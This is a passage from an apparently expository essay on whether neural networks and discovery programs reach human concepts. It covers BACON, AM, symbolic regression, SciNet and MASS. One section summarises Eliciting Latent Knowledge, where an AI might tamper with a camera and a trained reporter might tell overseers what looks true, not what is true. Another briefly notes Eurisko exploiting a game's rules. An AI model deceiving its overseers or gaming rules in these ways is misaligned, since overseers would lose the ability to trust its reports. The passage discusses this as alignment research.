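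The argument about observers is strongest as a warning about evidence. People build cameras to record the light that human eyes can see, and then choose what to photograph and what to write about. Networks trained on these photographs and texts may agree with us for that reason alone. More datasets would not remove the problem, because they also come from instruments people built.

### A curve that rises and falls

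Chris Olah, a pioneer in studying the internals of neural networks, expects the ease of interpreting a model to change as models become more capable. The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger summarised this expectation as a curve in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019). In this view, very simple models are easy to interpret. Somewhat stronger models are harder, because they lack the capacity to express the concepts they need and rely on confused substitutes. As models approach human performance, their concepts become crisper and more familiar. Beyond human performance, the concepts stay crisp but become increasingly alien, and the models become harder to interpret again.

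The rising part of the curve was based on Olah's experience that stronger image classifiers had clearer concepts. InceptionV1, for example, was easier to interpret than the older and weaker AlexNet. The two networks also differ in design, so the comparison can't show that capability made the difference. The falling part was a conjecture. In the comments on Hubinger's post, Olah discussed AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that taught itself without human games. He called a guess about it "wild speculation", but thought that it must have abstractions human players lack. He hoped that people could still understand them with effort, and he took the downward slope to mean that useful concepts would take more and more effort to learn.

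Daniel Filan, reviewing the post later, found the evidence weak because researchers did not know how the classifiers constructed their apparent concepts, and because a wide enough search for the image that most activates a unit produces bizarre, unrecognizable pictures. Filan also pointed out that familiar concepts may be hard to recover. People understand their own concepts well enough, but neuroscientists struggle to find them in the brain's wiring and chemistry.

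The curve assumes that capability is a single quantity that passes human level at one point, but current models exceed people at some tasks and trail them at others. It also assumes that confused concepts come from a lack of capacity rather than, say, poor data, and that the interpreter's abilities stay fixed. Hubinger suspects that the final drop reflects unaided human readers, and that legibility might level off or keep rising for people assisted by AI.

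To test the curve, researchers would need a series of networks that differ only in size or length of training and that range from weak to superhuman at one task, such as Go. Trained people would study a feature of each network for a fixed time, then predict which new positions would activate it and what altering it would do. If the curve is right, their scores would rise as the networks approached expert human play and fall as the networks surpassed it. A steady decline, or a peak at some other strength, would count against the curve. Researchers could also check whether strong networks trained independently share the features that people find hard to read, as they should if those features are crisp but alien concepts.

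### When the better predictor uses different terms

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the non-profit Alignment Research Center, considers what happens if people need an answer from a system whose concepts differ from theirs. Its example is an AI that guards a diamond. One part of the AI, the predictor, forecasts what a camera will show after any sequence of actions, and the AI chooses actions that lead to good-looking pictures. Some of these sequences would leave a fake diamond on the pedestal or tamper with the camera. The predictor must somehow represent the tampering, because its forecasts depend on it.

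The researchers therefore want to train a second part, the reporter, to read the predictor's internal activity and answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They can train it only on cases simple enough for people to check. Two very different reporters would get all of those cases right. A "direct translator" converts the predictor's knowledge into human terms. A "human simulator" works out what a person watching the video would believe. As in the puzzle of grue, but with higher stakes, "the diamond is safe" and "the diamond looks safe to a person" agree on every example that anyone can label.

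A mismatch in concepts can make training favour the wrong reporter. If the predictor tracks what is at each point in space, the translator has to search all the points for the diamond. If the predictor tracks atoms or fields, the translator has to be longer still. The human simulator stays the same size because it depends only on how people think. Training with a bias towards simplicity would therefore select the simulator once the predictor became complicated enough. Natural latents would not solve this problem, because they guarantee that a translation exists but not that it is short enough for training to find.

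Christiano and colleagues don't claim that any of this is likely. They reject a training strategy if they can describe even one plausible way for it to fail. They doubt that an AI's physics will differ fundamentally from ours and worry more about "messy" mismatches, in which a person would not recognise the system's internal quantities as concepts. They thought the large language models of 2021 might use mostly human concepts that nobody had yet identified, or might do some thinking that has no short explanation.

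### A position between the two

*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, a 2026 post, accepts that learners often converge on the same concepts but attributes this to the similar pressures they face, comparing learned concepts to the bodies of sharks and dolphins. The most widespread pressure is to save memory and computation. A full physical description of an apple involves about 10²⁵ quantities, but treating it as a single object with a position and a momentum is often enough. The post predicts that any learner with limited resources will find simplifications like this, so basic concepts such as objects in space should be very widely shared.

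Further agreement depends on what else the learners share. The post predicts that aliens under the same physics would have arithmetic, geometry and a notion of cause. If they also lived at our scale, they would probably have concepts of containers, tools and obstacles, and if they studied Earth, they would learn the concepts of apples, money and promises. Concepts can also diverge because complex ones depend on simpler ones, much as a shark's shape depends on its backbone. Two learners that differ in an early concept may therefore differ in everything they build on it.

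One commenter objected that this view differs little from the natural abstraction hypothesis, because the pressures that matter, to predict well and to use few resources, are practically universal. That seems right for objects and arithmetic, but the two views still differ over concepts that depend on further shared conditions, such as similar senses or a similar network design. A greater weakness of this view is that it can explain almost any result after the fact, since agreement can be attributed to similar pressures and disagreement to different ones. It becomes testable only if someone states in advance which changes should stop learners from sharing which concepts.

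### Experiments that would separate the views

If researchers changed a network's design but kept its data and accuracy the same, some of its main concepts could disappear under the convergent view but not under the natural abstraction hypothesis. Researchers could also give two networks data on the same physical process from different sensors, such as a camera and a vibration detector. If both networks predict the same later events, the natural abstraction hypothesis implies that they should share the variables those events depend on. On Rescher's view, each network might organise its concepts of the process around whatever its sensors register best.

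On the convergent view, we should also expect agreement to be fragile. Two concepts could match on ordinary inputs but differ on adversarial examples, as when an image classifier labels a picture of an apple as a toaster. A concept that was part of the structure of the world should apply more reliably to such examples.

The natural abstraction hypothesis and the curve also differ on superhuman systems. The hypothesis implies that these systems will use unfamiliar concepts only where human predictions fell short, and the curve does not. If the hypothesis is right, a network that forecasts the weather better than any meteorologist should still use pressure and temperature wherever those were already enough for a good forecast.

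## Programs that search for equations in variables people supply

The oldest experiments on whether machines reach human concepts used programs that print their findings as formulas. Anyone who knows some algebra can read these formulas without a probe. It is harder to tell how much of a formula the program found and how much its builders supplied, because the builders chose the measurements and the operations the program could apply to them, and they usually knew the answer already.

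### BACON and the planets

BACON was a series of programs that Pat Langley, Herbert Simon and their colleagues developed from the late 1970s. Langley and Zytkow (1988), in *Data-Driven Approaches to Empirical Discovery*, describe the three rules at its core. When two quantities rise together, BACON computes their ratio. When one rises as the other falls, it computes their product. When a quantity is nearly the same in every case, BACON proposes that it is constant. BACON adds each new ratio or product to the original measurements and can then apply the same rules to it.

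In 1618 Johannes Kepler found a law connecting a planet's average distance from the Sun, D, with the time it takes to complete an orbit, P. The table applies BACON's rules to Mercury, Venus and Earth, with distances in multiples of Earth's and times in years.

| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mercury | 0.387 | 0.241 | 1.606 | 0.621 | 0.998 |
| Venus | 0.723 | 0.615 | 1.176 | 0.850 | 0.999 |
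| Earth | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

D and P rise together, so the program divides one by the other. D/P falls as D rises, so it multiplies them and gets D²/P. D²/P rises as D/P falls, so it multiplies those two and gets D³/P². This is constant to within about 0.2%, and the program proposes that it has the same value for every planet, which is Kepler's third law.

The first version of BACON had an easier job. Its data described three imaginary planets, with distances of 1, 4 and 9 and periods of 1, 8 and 27, and its developers acknowledged that they had contrived the numbers to fit the law exactly. Heeffer, in *Models of Scientific Discovery*, points out that a quadratic formula fits the same planets just as well:

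P = (11/60)D² + (17/12)D − 6/10

You can fit a quadratic to almost any three points, including the real ones in the table. The quadratic through Mercury, Venus and Earth gives Saturn a period of about 47 years, whereas Kepler's law gives the correct 29.5. But data from the first three planets alone can't show which formula is right. BACON returned Kepler's law because its rules build ratios and products, not sums of powers. Heeffer suspects that the developers set up the rules to get this result. That seems too harsh, because much the same rules also recovered Galileo's law of falling bodies and Boyle's law of gases. The rules do favour laws built from ratios and products, though, and such laws are common in elementary physics.

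### Quantities that were not in the data

Later versions recovered some quantities that nobody had supplied. Langley, Bradshaw and Simon (1982), in *Data-Driven and Expectation-Driven Discovery of Empirical Laws*, describe how BACON.5 found the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume, temperature and amount of a gas. With the temperature and amount fixed, pressure times volume stayed constant. The program then changed the temperature, treated that constant as a new measurement, and found that its values lay on a straight line. Although the data contained only Celsius readings, the line reaches zero at −273 °C, absolute zero, the lowest possible temperature.

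BACON could also define a property for objects identified only by name. Langley and his colleagues gave it the currents produced by three batteries, A, B and C, through three wires, X, Y and Z. With battery A, the wires carried currents of 3.48, 4.88 and 3.06. The program assigned these numbers to the wires as a new property, which at this stage only restated the measurements. With battery B, however, every current was 1.144 times the wire's assigned number, and with battery C it was 1.600 times. One number per wire, which physicists call conductance, was therefore enough for all three batteries. Conductance is rather like a natural latent, because you can work it out, up to a choice of units, from experiments with any one battery.

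Alai objects in *A.I., Scientific Discovery and Realism* that BACON identifies the new property only by its effect, like someone who explains that opium makes people sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power. In chemistry, BACON.5 found that the weight of hydrogen per unit volume was 2 × 0.0446 for water and 3 × 0.0446 for ammonia, but only a reader who already knows about atoms will see atomic weights in these numbers. The objection is fair, although a number that predicts a wire's current with a new battery is already a useful concept. BACON's conductance matches ours only in a limited sense, because physicists also connect conductance to a wire's length, thickness and material, and in this run the program connected it to nothing else.

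A successor called FAHRENHEIT searched for the limits within which a law holds. In one simulated experiment, it mixed 0.1 kg of water at 30 °C with 5 kg of mercury. Its formula for the final temperature worked only if the mercury started between −18 and 142 °C. At those limits the mixture ends up at about 0 and 100 °C, where water freezes and boils. FAHRENHEIT had therefore found the freezing and boiling points of water, but only as limits on where its formula worked.

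### Who found the right variables?

Chalmers, French and Hofstadter (1992) argue in *High-level perception, representation, and analogy* that BACON leaves out an essential part of discovery. People have to organise a chaotic world into a description before they can look for laws in it, and BACON's developers did this by hand. Chalmers and his colleagues also argue that adding a separate module to supply the descriptions would not fix the problem, because perceiving a situation and reasoning about it cannot be separated even in principle.

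The history of optics suggests that choosing the variables can be a hard part of discovering a law. When light enters water it bends, and the sine of its angle in air is a fixed multiple of the sine of its angle in water. BACON.4 recovered this law from a table of sines, and its developers admitted that they had simply told the program to examine sines. Kepler, one of the best mathematicians of his age, had to search for the right quantities himself. In 1604 he drew the rays as lines in a diagram and looked for a fixed ratio between pairs of line segments. Heeffer lists eleven ratios that Kepler tried, all of them wrong, although the right ones were in the same diagram.

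He also had misleading data. The standard tables went back to Ptolemy, who gave refracted angles of 8, 15.5, 22.5, 29, 35, 40.5, 45.5 and 50 degrees for light entering water at angles from 10 to 80 degrees, in intervals of 10. Each increase in the refracted angle is exactly half a degree smaller than the one before, so somebody had evidently adjusted the measurements to fit an arithmetical rule. The figures fit r = 0.825i − 0.0025i² perfectly, where i is the angle in air and r the angle in water. Heeffer concludes that a version of BACON that could fit polynomials would have discovered this rule instead of the law of refraction. Kepler, working from a later author's copy, recognised that someone had adjusted the figures.

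Some programs could help choose the variables. Langley reports in *Rediscovering Physics with BACON.3* that the program could discover and ignore irrelevant variables, so users could supply more than it needed. COPER, a program from 1986, could use the physical units of the supplied variables to detect that another was missing, but people had to supply the units.

The developers' best defence is that they claimed less than their critics supposed. In 1982 Langley and colleagues wrote that BACON covered only descriptive laws, not explanations such as the atomic theory, and that they did not intend it to replicate the historical details of discoveries. They were less careful in a 1987 book, which presented the program as explaining how scientists make discoveries. Simon, in *The Scientist as Problem Solver*, goes further and argues that discovery needs no theory of its own because it is just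 ordinary problem solving.

In *Laboratory Replication of Scientific Discovery Processes*, published two years before the 1992 critique, Qin and Simon gave 14 people the distances and periods of the planets without telling them what the numbers represented. Four of them found Kepler's law, and a fifth came very close, using rules of thumb similar to BACON's. This is good evidence that people do search for formulas in something like BACON's way. But Kepler worked on the astronomer Tycho Brahe's observations for seventeen years before he found the law. Qin and Simon's volunteers had modern algebra, but they were probably saved most of the work by having the right two columns of numbers and a reason to think that some formula connected them.

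### AM, Eurisko and a language suited to mathematics

In the 1970s the computer scientist Douglas Lenat wrote AM, short for Automated Mathematician, to try to automate the invention of concepts. The program started with about 100 basic concepts, such as sets, lists and equality, and about 250 rules of thumb for creating new concepts and judging which were interesting. It was given no measurements to explain. Each concept was a short program in the language Lisp, and AM made new ones by specialising, generalising or combining those it had. For example, a program that checks whether two lists have the same length amounts to the concept of equal numbers, and specialising the concept of number to those with exactly two divisors gives the primes.

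AM reached the natural numbers, multiplication, divisors and prime numbers. It also arrived at the theorem that every whole number above 1 is a product of primes in only one way, and at Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. It did not prove either. As it moved further from its starting concepts, it found less of interest, which Lenat attributed to its fixed set of rules.

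His next program, Eurisko, could therefore change its own rules. Its best-known success came in a 1981 tournament of the space-combat game Traveller, which it won by designing a fleet of 96 ships, most of them stationary, lightly armoured and equipped with many small weapons. The organisers changed the rules, and Eurisko won again the next year by destroying its own ships. Human players had overlooked these tactics but could understand them at once. In the terms used here, the tactics were translatable, as expected from a program that worked with rules people had written.

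In a 1984 critique, Ritchie and Hanna argued that Lenat's published account did not explain how AM made its discoveries. Some rules relied on undefined phrases, such as two expressions being "structurally similar", and the program's control was more complicated than Lenat had described. Another rule gave priority to any concept the user had recently mentioned, so Lenat could have steered AM towards results he recognised. Outsiders could do little to check this because Lenat kept the code confidential during his lifetime. Copies turned up in public archives in 2023.

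In the same year, Lenat and John Seely Brown conceded that any system that generated enough short Lisp programs would produce some that an observer could interpret as equally sophisticated mathematics. They attributed AM's success partly to how well Lisp suited its subject. If you change a symbol in a short Lisp program that describes a mathematical idea, you have a fair chance of getting another one. They saw this as a reason to look for other languages with the same property. It also qualifies Minsky's argument that any mind searching among simple ideas will find the same ones. As with green and grue, what counts as simple depends on the vocabulary you start with, and people had designed AM's vocabulary. Lenat's critics and defenders could both accept that Lisp made elementary number theory easy for AM to reach, but this doesn't tell us whether it would be easy for a very different learner.

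### How modern symbolic regression works

Modern symbolic regression tries far more formulas than BACON did. The user supplies the data and a set of building blocks, such as addition, multiplication, square roots and constants. In the most common method, the program assembles a few thousand formulas at random and measures how well each one fits the data. It keeps the better formulas, changes symbols in some of them, swaps parts between others, and repeats this for many generations.

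Accuracy can't be the only criterion, because a long enough formula can fit any finite set of data, including the errors in it. Programs therefore also measure length. Take the problem of predicting a planet's period from its distance, for the six planets that Kepler knew, and count every variable and operation as one symbol:

| Formula for P | Length | Average error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| D | 1 | 37% |
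| D × D | 3 | 69% |
| D × √D | 4 | under 0.1% |

The program can discard D × D, because D is both shorter and more accurate. It keeps D, which is the shorter of the other two, and D × √D, which is the more accurate. Plotted by length and error, the formulas left after a full search form a trade-off curve called a Pareto frontier. Researchers usually look for the point where the error drops sharply and longer formulas reduce it only slightly. Here that point is D × √D, which is Kepler's law again. A longer formula could remove the last few hundredths of a per cent of error, but mostly by fitting rounding errors.

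The building blocks matter as much as the search. If the user had left out square roots and powers, the program would have returned a longer, clumsier approximation that few readers would recognise. Larger sets of blocks avoid this problem but make the search much harder. Programs can check every possibility only when the formula is short. In 2022 Virgolin and Pissis proved that the general problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case efficiently.

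### Physics in the scoring rule

In 2009 Michael Schmidt and Hod Lipson applied the method to motion-tracking data from real oscillators and pendulums. One was a double pendulum, in which one pendulum hangs from the end of another and the motion is chaotic. Their program, later sold as Eureqa, recovered formulas for energy and other quantities from which physicists derive motion. Schmidt and Lipson reported that it did so without prior knowledge of physics.

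A program that searches for conserved quantities has to reject formulas that are constant whatever the values of the variables, such as "7" or sin²θ + cos²θ, because they contain no information about a pendulum's motion. Schmidt and Lipson therefore scored each formula by how well it predicted the way the measured variables changed relative to one another.

Hillar and Sommer showed in 2012 that this approach already contained Newton's second law and Hamilton's equations. The Hamiltonian, H, of a simple pendulum is its energy written in terms of its position x and its momentum p. Hamilton's equations say how to get the motion from it:

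dx/dt = ∂H/∂p and dp/dt = −∂H/∂x

The first equation gives the rate at which the position changes, and the second does the same for the momentum. If a program rewards formulas whose derivatives match the observed motion in this way, the energy will score well, because physicists know that it satisfies these equations. The program also received positions and their rates of change, the variables that mechanics uses. It found which energy function governed the motion of each pendulum, a considerable feat with noisy data and a chaotic system, but it did not discover that a single energy function governs the motion.

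### Libraries, symmetries and units

SINDy, which Brunton, Proctor and Kutz introduced in 2016, makes the human contribution easier to see. The user lists terms that might appear in an equation for how a system changes. For a system with variables x, y and z, the list could contain a constant, the variables, their squares and their pairwise products. SINDy estimates from the data how fast each variable changes, fits a weighted sum of all the terms to that rate, and sets as many weights as possible to zero.

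One of its test cases was the Lorenz system, a chaotic set of three equations from a simplified model of the atmosphere. With the list above, each equation has ten candidate terms, so SINDy has to find 30 weights, of which only seven should be non-zero. It recovered the correct equations from noisy data. The method works if the true equation can be written with few terms from the user's list. For example, a pendulum's acceleration is proportional to the sine of its angle, so one term is enough if the list includes the sine. If the list contains only powers, SINDy can at best return several whose sum approximates a sine, and the reader has to notice the resemblance.

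AI Feynman, which Silviu-Marian Udrescu and Max Tegmark published in 2020, breaks a problem into smaller ones. It first trains a neural network to imitate the unknown formula, so that it can estimate values for combinations that are missing from the data. It then tests for simplifying patterns. For instance, if the formula f(x, y) is the sum of one part that depends only on x and another that depends only on y, then

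f(x₁, y₁) + f(x₂, y₂) = f(x₁, y₂) + f(x₂, y₁)

for any choice of values. If the network passes this test, the program can look for each part separately. It also uses physical units. The period of a pendulum with small swings depends on its length L, in metres, and the strength of gravity g, in metres per second squared. The only combination of the two that comes out in seconds is a constant times √(L/g), so there is little left to search for.

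Udrescu and Tegmark tested the program on 100 equations from *The Feynman Lectures on Physics*. It recovered all of them, while Eureqa recovered 71. On a harder set of physics equations it recovered 90%, compared with 15% for the best earlier software. However, the program is built to favor the kinds of formula that are common in elementary physics, and it needs a great deal of data. The test also counts any formula that disagrees with the textbook as a failure, so a machine could not score well by using concepts of its own.

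### Systems from 2025 and 2026

Recent systems automate some of the choices that people used to make. Al-Khwarizmi, which Mower and Bou-Ammar introduced in 2025, uses a language model to propose SINDy's list of terms and its settings, then revise them based on the results. In tests on 198 systems, it did 20% better than the best alternative. People still contribute indirectly, because the language model was trained on human scientific writing and may have memorized some of the equations.

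AI-Newton, a 2025 program by Fang and colleagues, gets closer to inventing variables. It started with positions, times, geometric information and the settings of 46 simulated mechanics experiments, but no concept of mass, force or energy. It proposed new quantities and kept those that allowed simpler laws to cover more experiments, and it recovered Newton's second law, the conservation of energy and the law of gravitation. This extends what BACON did with conductance to most of elementary mechanics, and it answers part of the objection raised by Chalmers and colleagues. But the experiments were simulations that obeyed Newton's laws, with the objects already separated and their positions measured. The developers also decided what would count as a plausible new concept.

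In a 2026 assessment of the field, King values BACON mainly for breaking part of discovery into explicit steps. He thinks the problem AM and Eurisko addressed is still unsolved, namely how to build a machine that changes its own language and invents concepts its designers did not specify.

### Short laws and lucky fits

A program that searches among formulas built from variables people supply can return only formulas in those variables. People can read its output because they designed the program that way, so its readability is no evidence that a learner free to choose its own concepts would have used the same ones.

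Such a program can still fail, so its successes are evidence about the world. A formula of four symbols might not have predicted the periods of six planets to within 0.1%. Suppose a wrong formula had a one-in-a-thousand chance of coming that close for any one planet. Earth fits automatically because of the units, so the chance of fitting the other five would be one in 10¹⁵. Even a search through a billion formulas would be very unlikely to find such a fit by luck. Short, accurate laws of planetary motion therefore exist, as the natural abstraction hypothesis would lead us to expect.

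Looser fits deserve less trust. The Titius–Bode law, which astronomers took seriously in the eighteenth century, gives the planets' distances from the Sun, in multiples of Earth's distance, as 0.4 + 0.3k, where k is 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. It is within about 5% for Mercury, Venus, Earth and Mars, and it even works for Uranus. But it puts Neptune at 38.8, when the true figure is about 30. Symbolic regression on the planets known in 1780 could easily have returned this formula, and neither its length nor its accuracy would have shown that it was not a law.

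In some subjects, these programs find only complicated rules. In 1991 a program called GOLEM looked for rules that predict which parts of a protein coil into a helix. One of its rules, which Alai reproduces, has seven conditions on neighbouring parts of the chain, such as "neither aromatic nor proline". Rules of this kind failed about 20% of the time. A chemist can read the rule, but it is hard to see a concept in it. Neural networks have since become much better at predicting protein structure, without explicit rules of this sort. Perhaps they rely on short laws that GOLEM's vocabulary couldn't express, or perhaps no short laws exist. A search in human notation fails in both cases, so it can't show which is true.

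## Networks left to choose their own variables

Researchers can give a neural network raw observations, let it form whatever internal quantities help it to predict, and then examine those quantities. If they match the ones in physics textbooks, that is better evidence of convergence than a formula written in variables people supplied. But people still choose the examples, questions and penalties used in training, and these can influence which quantities the network forms almost as strongly as a list of variables would.

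### Answers through a bottleneck

*Discovering physical concepts with neural networks* (Iten, Metger and colleagues, 2018) describes SciNet, a system that imitates how physicists work. One network, the encoder, converts observations into a handful of numbers. A second network, the decoder, receives a question and must answer it using only those numbers. For a particle moving at constant speed, the observations might be its first few seconds of motion, and the question might be where it will be at some later time. Two numbers, the starting position and the speed, would be enough to answer it. Training rewards correct answers, and nobody tells the encoder what the numbers should represent.

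In the first test, SciNet received 50 successive positions of a simulated oscillator that gradually loses energy, and had to predict its position at other times. It could summarize those positions with up to three numbers. After training, one number tracked the strength of the damping and another the stiffness of the spring, while the third stayed almost constant and so went unused. The predictions were off by less than 2% of the initial swing.

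In another test, a free particle hit a particle fixed to a rotating rod. SciNet was given data on both particles before the collision and on the free one afterwards, and had to predict where the rotating one would go. It stored the total angular momentum, which the collision leaves unchanged. Iten and colleagues had fixed the masses and the length of the rod, and the question given to the network already included the free particle's path after the collision, so the total angular momentum was the only other fact needed. The network could store only one number, which had to be the total angular momentum or a one-to-one function of it, such as its cube.

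The oscillator left SciNet more freedom, because it could have used two mixtures of stiffness and damping to answer every question equally well. SciNet represented stiffness and damping separately because its training penalised latent numbers that carry information about each other, and because Iten and colleagues had varied the two quantities independently. If stiffer springs in the data had also been more heavily damped, the same penalty would have favoured a mixture. Iten and colleagues acknowledge that separating correlated quantities needs further work. They also write that what makes a representation good is "a choice we have to make", not a property of the physical system.

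A third test used simulated measurements on qubits, the simplest quantum systems. SciNet's error dropped sharply once it had two numbers to describe one qubit or six to describe a pair, as many as quantum theory requires. The test recovered the number of variables but did not show that they were the ones physicists use.

### Angles around the Sun

In the test that made headlines, SciNet received simulated weekly observations, spanning Copernicus's lifetime, of the directions of the Sun and Mars as seen from Earth. It had to predict later pairs of angles from one week's pair. After training, each of its two latent variables was a weighted sum of the angles of Earth and Mars as seen from the Sun.

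Iten and colleagues had added a restriction that each latent number could change only by a fixed amount from one week to the next. This restriction nearly determines the result. In the simulation, both planets moved in circles at constant speed, Earth by about 6.9° a week and Mars by about 3.7°, so their angles around the Sun satisfy it exactly. The direction of Mars from Earth does not, because Mars appears to move backwards for a while whenever Earth overtakes it. The direction of the Sun from Earth does, because it always differs from Earth's angle around the Sun by half a turn. The input therefore already contained one of the two angles, and the network had to find only the other.

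The restriction can't separate the two angles either. Their sum and difference also change at constant rates, about 10.6° and 3.2° a week, so mixtures of the angles satisfy the restriction as well as the angles themselves do. *Discover physical concepts and equations with machine learning* (2024) repeats the experiment, requiring the hidden quantities to change uniformly, and again finds mixtures.

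The two numbers also don't show that the Sun is at the centre, and a follower of Ptolemy could have taken them as support for his Earth-centred system. In a simplified version of that system, Mars moves on a small circle whose centre travels around Earth on a larger one. The angle on the large circle equals Mars's angle around the Sun, and the angle on the small one equals Earth's angle around the Sun plus half a turn.

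Gary Marcus and Ernie Davis make a related objection in *Are Neural Networks About to Reinvent Physics?* (Nautilus, 2019). Nothing in the network marks its two numbers as angles around a fixed point rather than masses or electric charges that change over time. The researchers recognised them as angles. Marcus and Davis add that the real orbit of Mars is tilted by 1.8° relative to Earth's, so Mars also drifts north and south in the sky, which Copernicus had to account for and SciNet did not.

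The objections are right about Copernicus, but a network with no astronomy built in did find a simpler description than the one in its data, once simplicity was part of its task. Iten and colleagues also report that SciNet worked on every example they tried, so they did not select these four from a longer list that included failures.

### Counting the variables in a video

In *Discovering State Variables Hidden in Experimental Data*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2021) gave their networks much rawer data, namely videos of nine systems, including pendulums, a lava lamp and a fire. Each frame contains 49,152 numbers (128 × 128 pixels in three colours), but two numbers, an angle and an angular velocity, completely describe the state of a single pendulum.

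Chen and colleagues first trained a network to predict the next two frames from the previous two, through a bottleneck much larger than necessary. They then estimated the smallest sufficient size from geometry, because when they shrank the bottleneck directly, the predictions failed long before it reached that size. Each pair of frames produces one pattern of activity in the bottleneck, which can be treated as a point in a space. If the points lie along a curve, doubling the radius around one of them takes in about twice as many neighbours. On a surface it takes in about four times as many, and with d independent variables about 2ᵈ times as many. After estimating d, they trained a second network to compress the activity into d numbers and rebuild it.

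A double pendulum has four variables, the angle and angular velocity of each arm. The program's estimate was 4.7, according to Columbia Engineering (2022), the school where the team worked. Ordinary rounding would have given 5, but Chen and colleagues rounded their estimates to the nearest even number, reasoning that positions and velocities come in pairs, and got 4. That rule relies on knowledge of mechanics, although the method was supposed to need no knowledge of physics.

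Two of the four variables loosely matched the angles of the arms. The team compared the other two with angular and linear velocities, kinetic and potential energies, and various combinations, but found no good match and could not identify them. Even so, when the researchers fed predictions back into the system to forecast further ahead, the pendulum stayed recognisable for longer if the predictions passed through the four variables rather than through 64 or 8,192 numbers.

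This is the main early example of a working description that people do not recognise, and Columbia announced it as "alternative physics". The two unidentified variables are poor candidates for a concept of any kind, although they fit the definition of an alien concept because nobody has a short statement of them. Whenever the team restarted the program, it produced a different set of variables, though always the same number. Chen and colleagues also trained a small extra network on labelled examples, and it estimated the angles of both arms from the four variables with an error of about 10°, and the angular velocities less accurately.

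So the variables contained much of the usual information in scrambled form, and the training did nothing to discourage scrambling. Instead of an angle θ and an angular velocity ω, a network could store θ + ω³ and ω. Subtracting the cube of the second number from the first would recover the angle, but a researcher who compared the first number with every familiar quantity would find no match. The experiment is good evidence that many sets of variables can describe the same pendulum, but much weaker evidence that there is physics people have missed.

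Removing some of this freedom brings the variables closer to ours. *Aligning AI-driven Discovery with Human Intuition* (Zhang, Goldfeder and Lipson, 2024) used the same nine systems but penalised variables that change jerkily over time, and required a small network to forecast each moment's variables from those of the moment before. For systems whose true number of variables was known, its estimates of that number tended to be closer than the earlier method's. The new variables also shared more information with the ones physicists use, and symbolic regression could express them with sines, addition, subtraction and multiplication. *Automated Discovery of Operable Dynamics from Videos* (2024) likewise reports that a double pendulum's variables form an orderly space with such constraints and a disorganised one without them.

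Zhang and colleagues chose their conditions because they thought human variables typically meet them, so part of the match is by design. However, the conditions do not specify angles or velocities, and even a learner that wasn't designed to match human variables would find smooth variables with simple dynamics easier to forecast.

### One theory written 42 ways

If one network can describe a pendulum in many ways, two networks might describe it differently. Fu, Liu and Tegmark (2025) tested this in *Do Two AI Scientists Agree?*, using copies of a network called MASS that differ only in the random numbers they start from.

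For each physical system, MASS converts an object's position x and velocity y into a single number, S. A fixed layer calculates how S changes with x and y, and multiplies the results together to make candidate terms. A final layer, shared by all the systems, predicts the object's acceleration as a weighted sum of these terms. The terms are built from four vectors (x, y and the two slopes of S, written S_x and S_y) and six matrices (the second derivatives S_xx, S_yy and S_xy, and their inverses). Each term is a vector alone, or a vector multiplied by one or two matrices, which gives 4 + 6 × 4 + 6 × 6 × 4 = 172 terms.

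Physicists already have two theories of this form. If T is the kinetic energy and V the potential energy, the Hamiltonian theory uses S = T + V, and in the simplest cases the acceleration is −S_x. The Lagrangian theory uses S = T − V, and for motion in one dimension the acceleration is

(S_x − S_xy · y) / S_yy

Fu and colleagues began with the harmonic oscillator, a mass on a spring. In suitable units its acceleration is −x, so one term is enough to describe it. MASS learned to predict the motion accurately, but about 42 terms accounted for 99% of the size of its final weights, even though training penalised unnecessary terms.

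The 42 terms overlap. For example, if S is x²/2 + y²/2, then S_xx and S_yy are both 1, so S_x, S_xx · x and x/S_yy all equal x, and the network can divide the weight among them in any proportion. Fu and colleagues found that most of the terms were strongly correlated across positions.

Some terms that were interchangeable for the spring have different values for a second system, the pendulum. Its textbook energy is S = y²/2 + 1 − cos x, and its acceleration is −sin x. At x = 2 radians, S_x is 0.91, S_xx · x is −0.83 and x/S_yy is 2. The network therefore has to drop some of these terms or find another S for which they give the correct acceleration.

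Fu and colleagues trained networks on the spring, then added a pendulum, gravity and a spring obeying relativity, one every 10,000 training steps. In one network they examined closely, the number of significant terms fell from 20 to 6 for the spring, from 12 to 7 for the pendulum and from 10 to 5 for gravity. By the end it used almost the same six or seven terms for all four systems. Across 1,000 networks, with two invented systems added, the average number of terms also kept falling. Longer training could explain part of this fall, but on the spring alone the count had levelled off at about 42.

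In the network that Fu and colleagues examined, the surviving terms differed from the textbook ones, and each multiplied x by second derivatives of S or their inverses. They suspect that the network relied on x because it was trained first on the spring, where x alone gives the answer. When they started with harder systems, the networks relied more on S_x and y. The order in which a network is given evidence can therefore affect its theory. Iten and colleagues suggest that the same is true of people, whose theories may be the ones that followed most naturally from earlier theories rather than the simplest ones available.

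### Do the networks agree?

Fu and colleagues answer their own question with a qualified yes, but part of their evidence is weaker than it looks. They trained 50 networks on each system separately, reduced the terms in each network to the one pattern that explained most of their variation, and found that these patterns were strongly correlated between networks. For the simple systems, however, as they note in their appendix, the pattern is mainly the true acceleration, which any two accurate networks would share even if they had learned different theories.

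The function S is more informative. Fu and colleagues fitted it as a mixture of T and V, and counted a network as Hamiltonian if the coefficients of T and V had the same sign and as Lagrangian if they had opposite signs. On the spring and the pendulum, more than 90% of the networks were Hamiltonian. Starting with the gravity system, the networks shifted towards the Lagrangian. On the double pendulum, a fit based on the Lagrangian accounted for 97% of the variation, compared with 73% for the Hamiltonian.

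For the spring and the pendulum, the two theories differ only by a minus sign, because a network can turn one into the other by reversing the sign of V and of one weight. The choice of input partly explains the later shift. The Hamiltonian theory needs momentum, but MASS received velocity, and the two are not proportional under relativity. Fu and colleagues concede that this makes the shift not very surprising. But it can't be the whole explanation, because the shift began with gravity, where velocity would have worked as well as momentum.

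A more basic limit is that MASS builds its theories around a single scalar function, S, for each system. Physicists took about a century after Newton to develop this idea, but it was built into the network from the start. Fu and colleagues find no description of classical mechanics besides the Hamiltonian and the Lagrangian, but they searched only theories of this form. The networks also share a design, so their agreement may come from a common inductive bias. In early trials, larger networks seemed to agree more, but networks of a different design were too unstable to test properly.

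### Forty-six experiments and a rule for concepts

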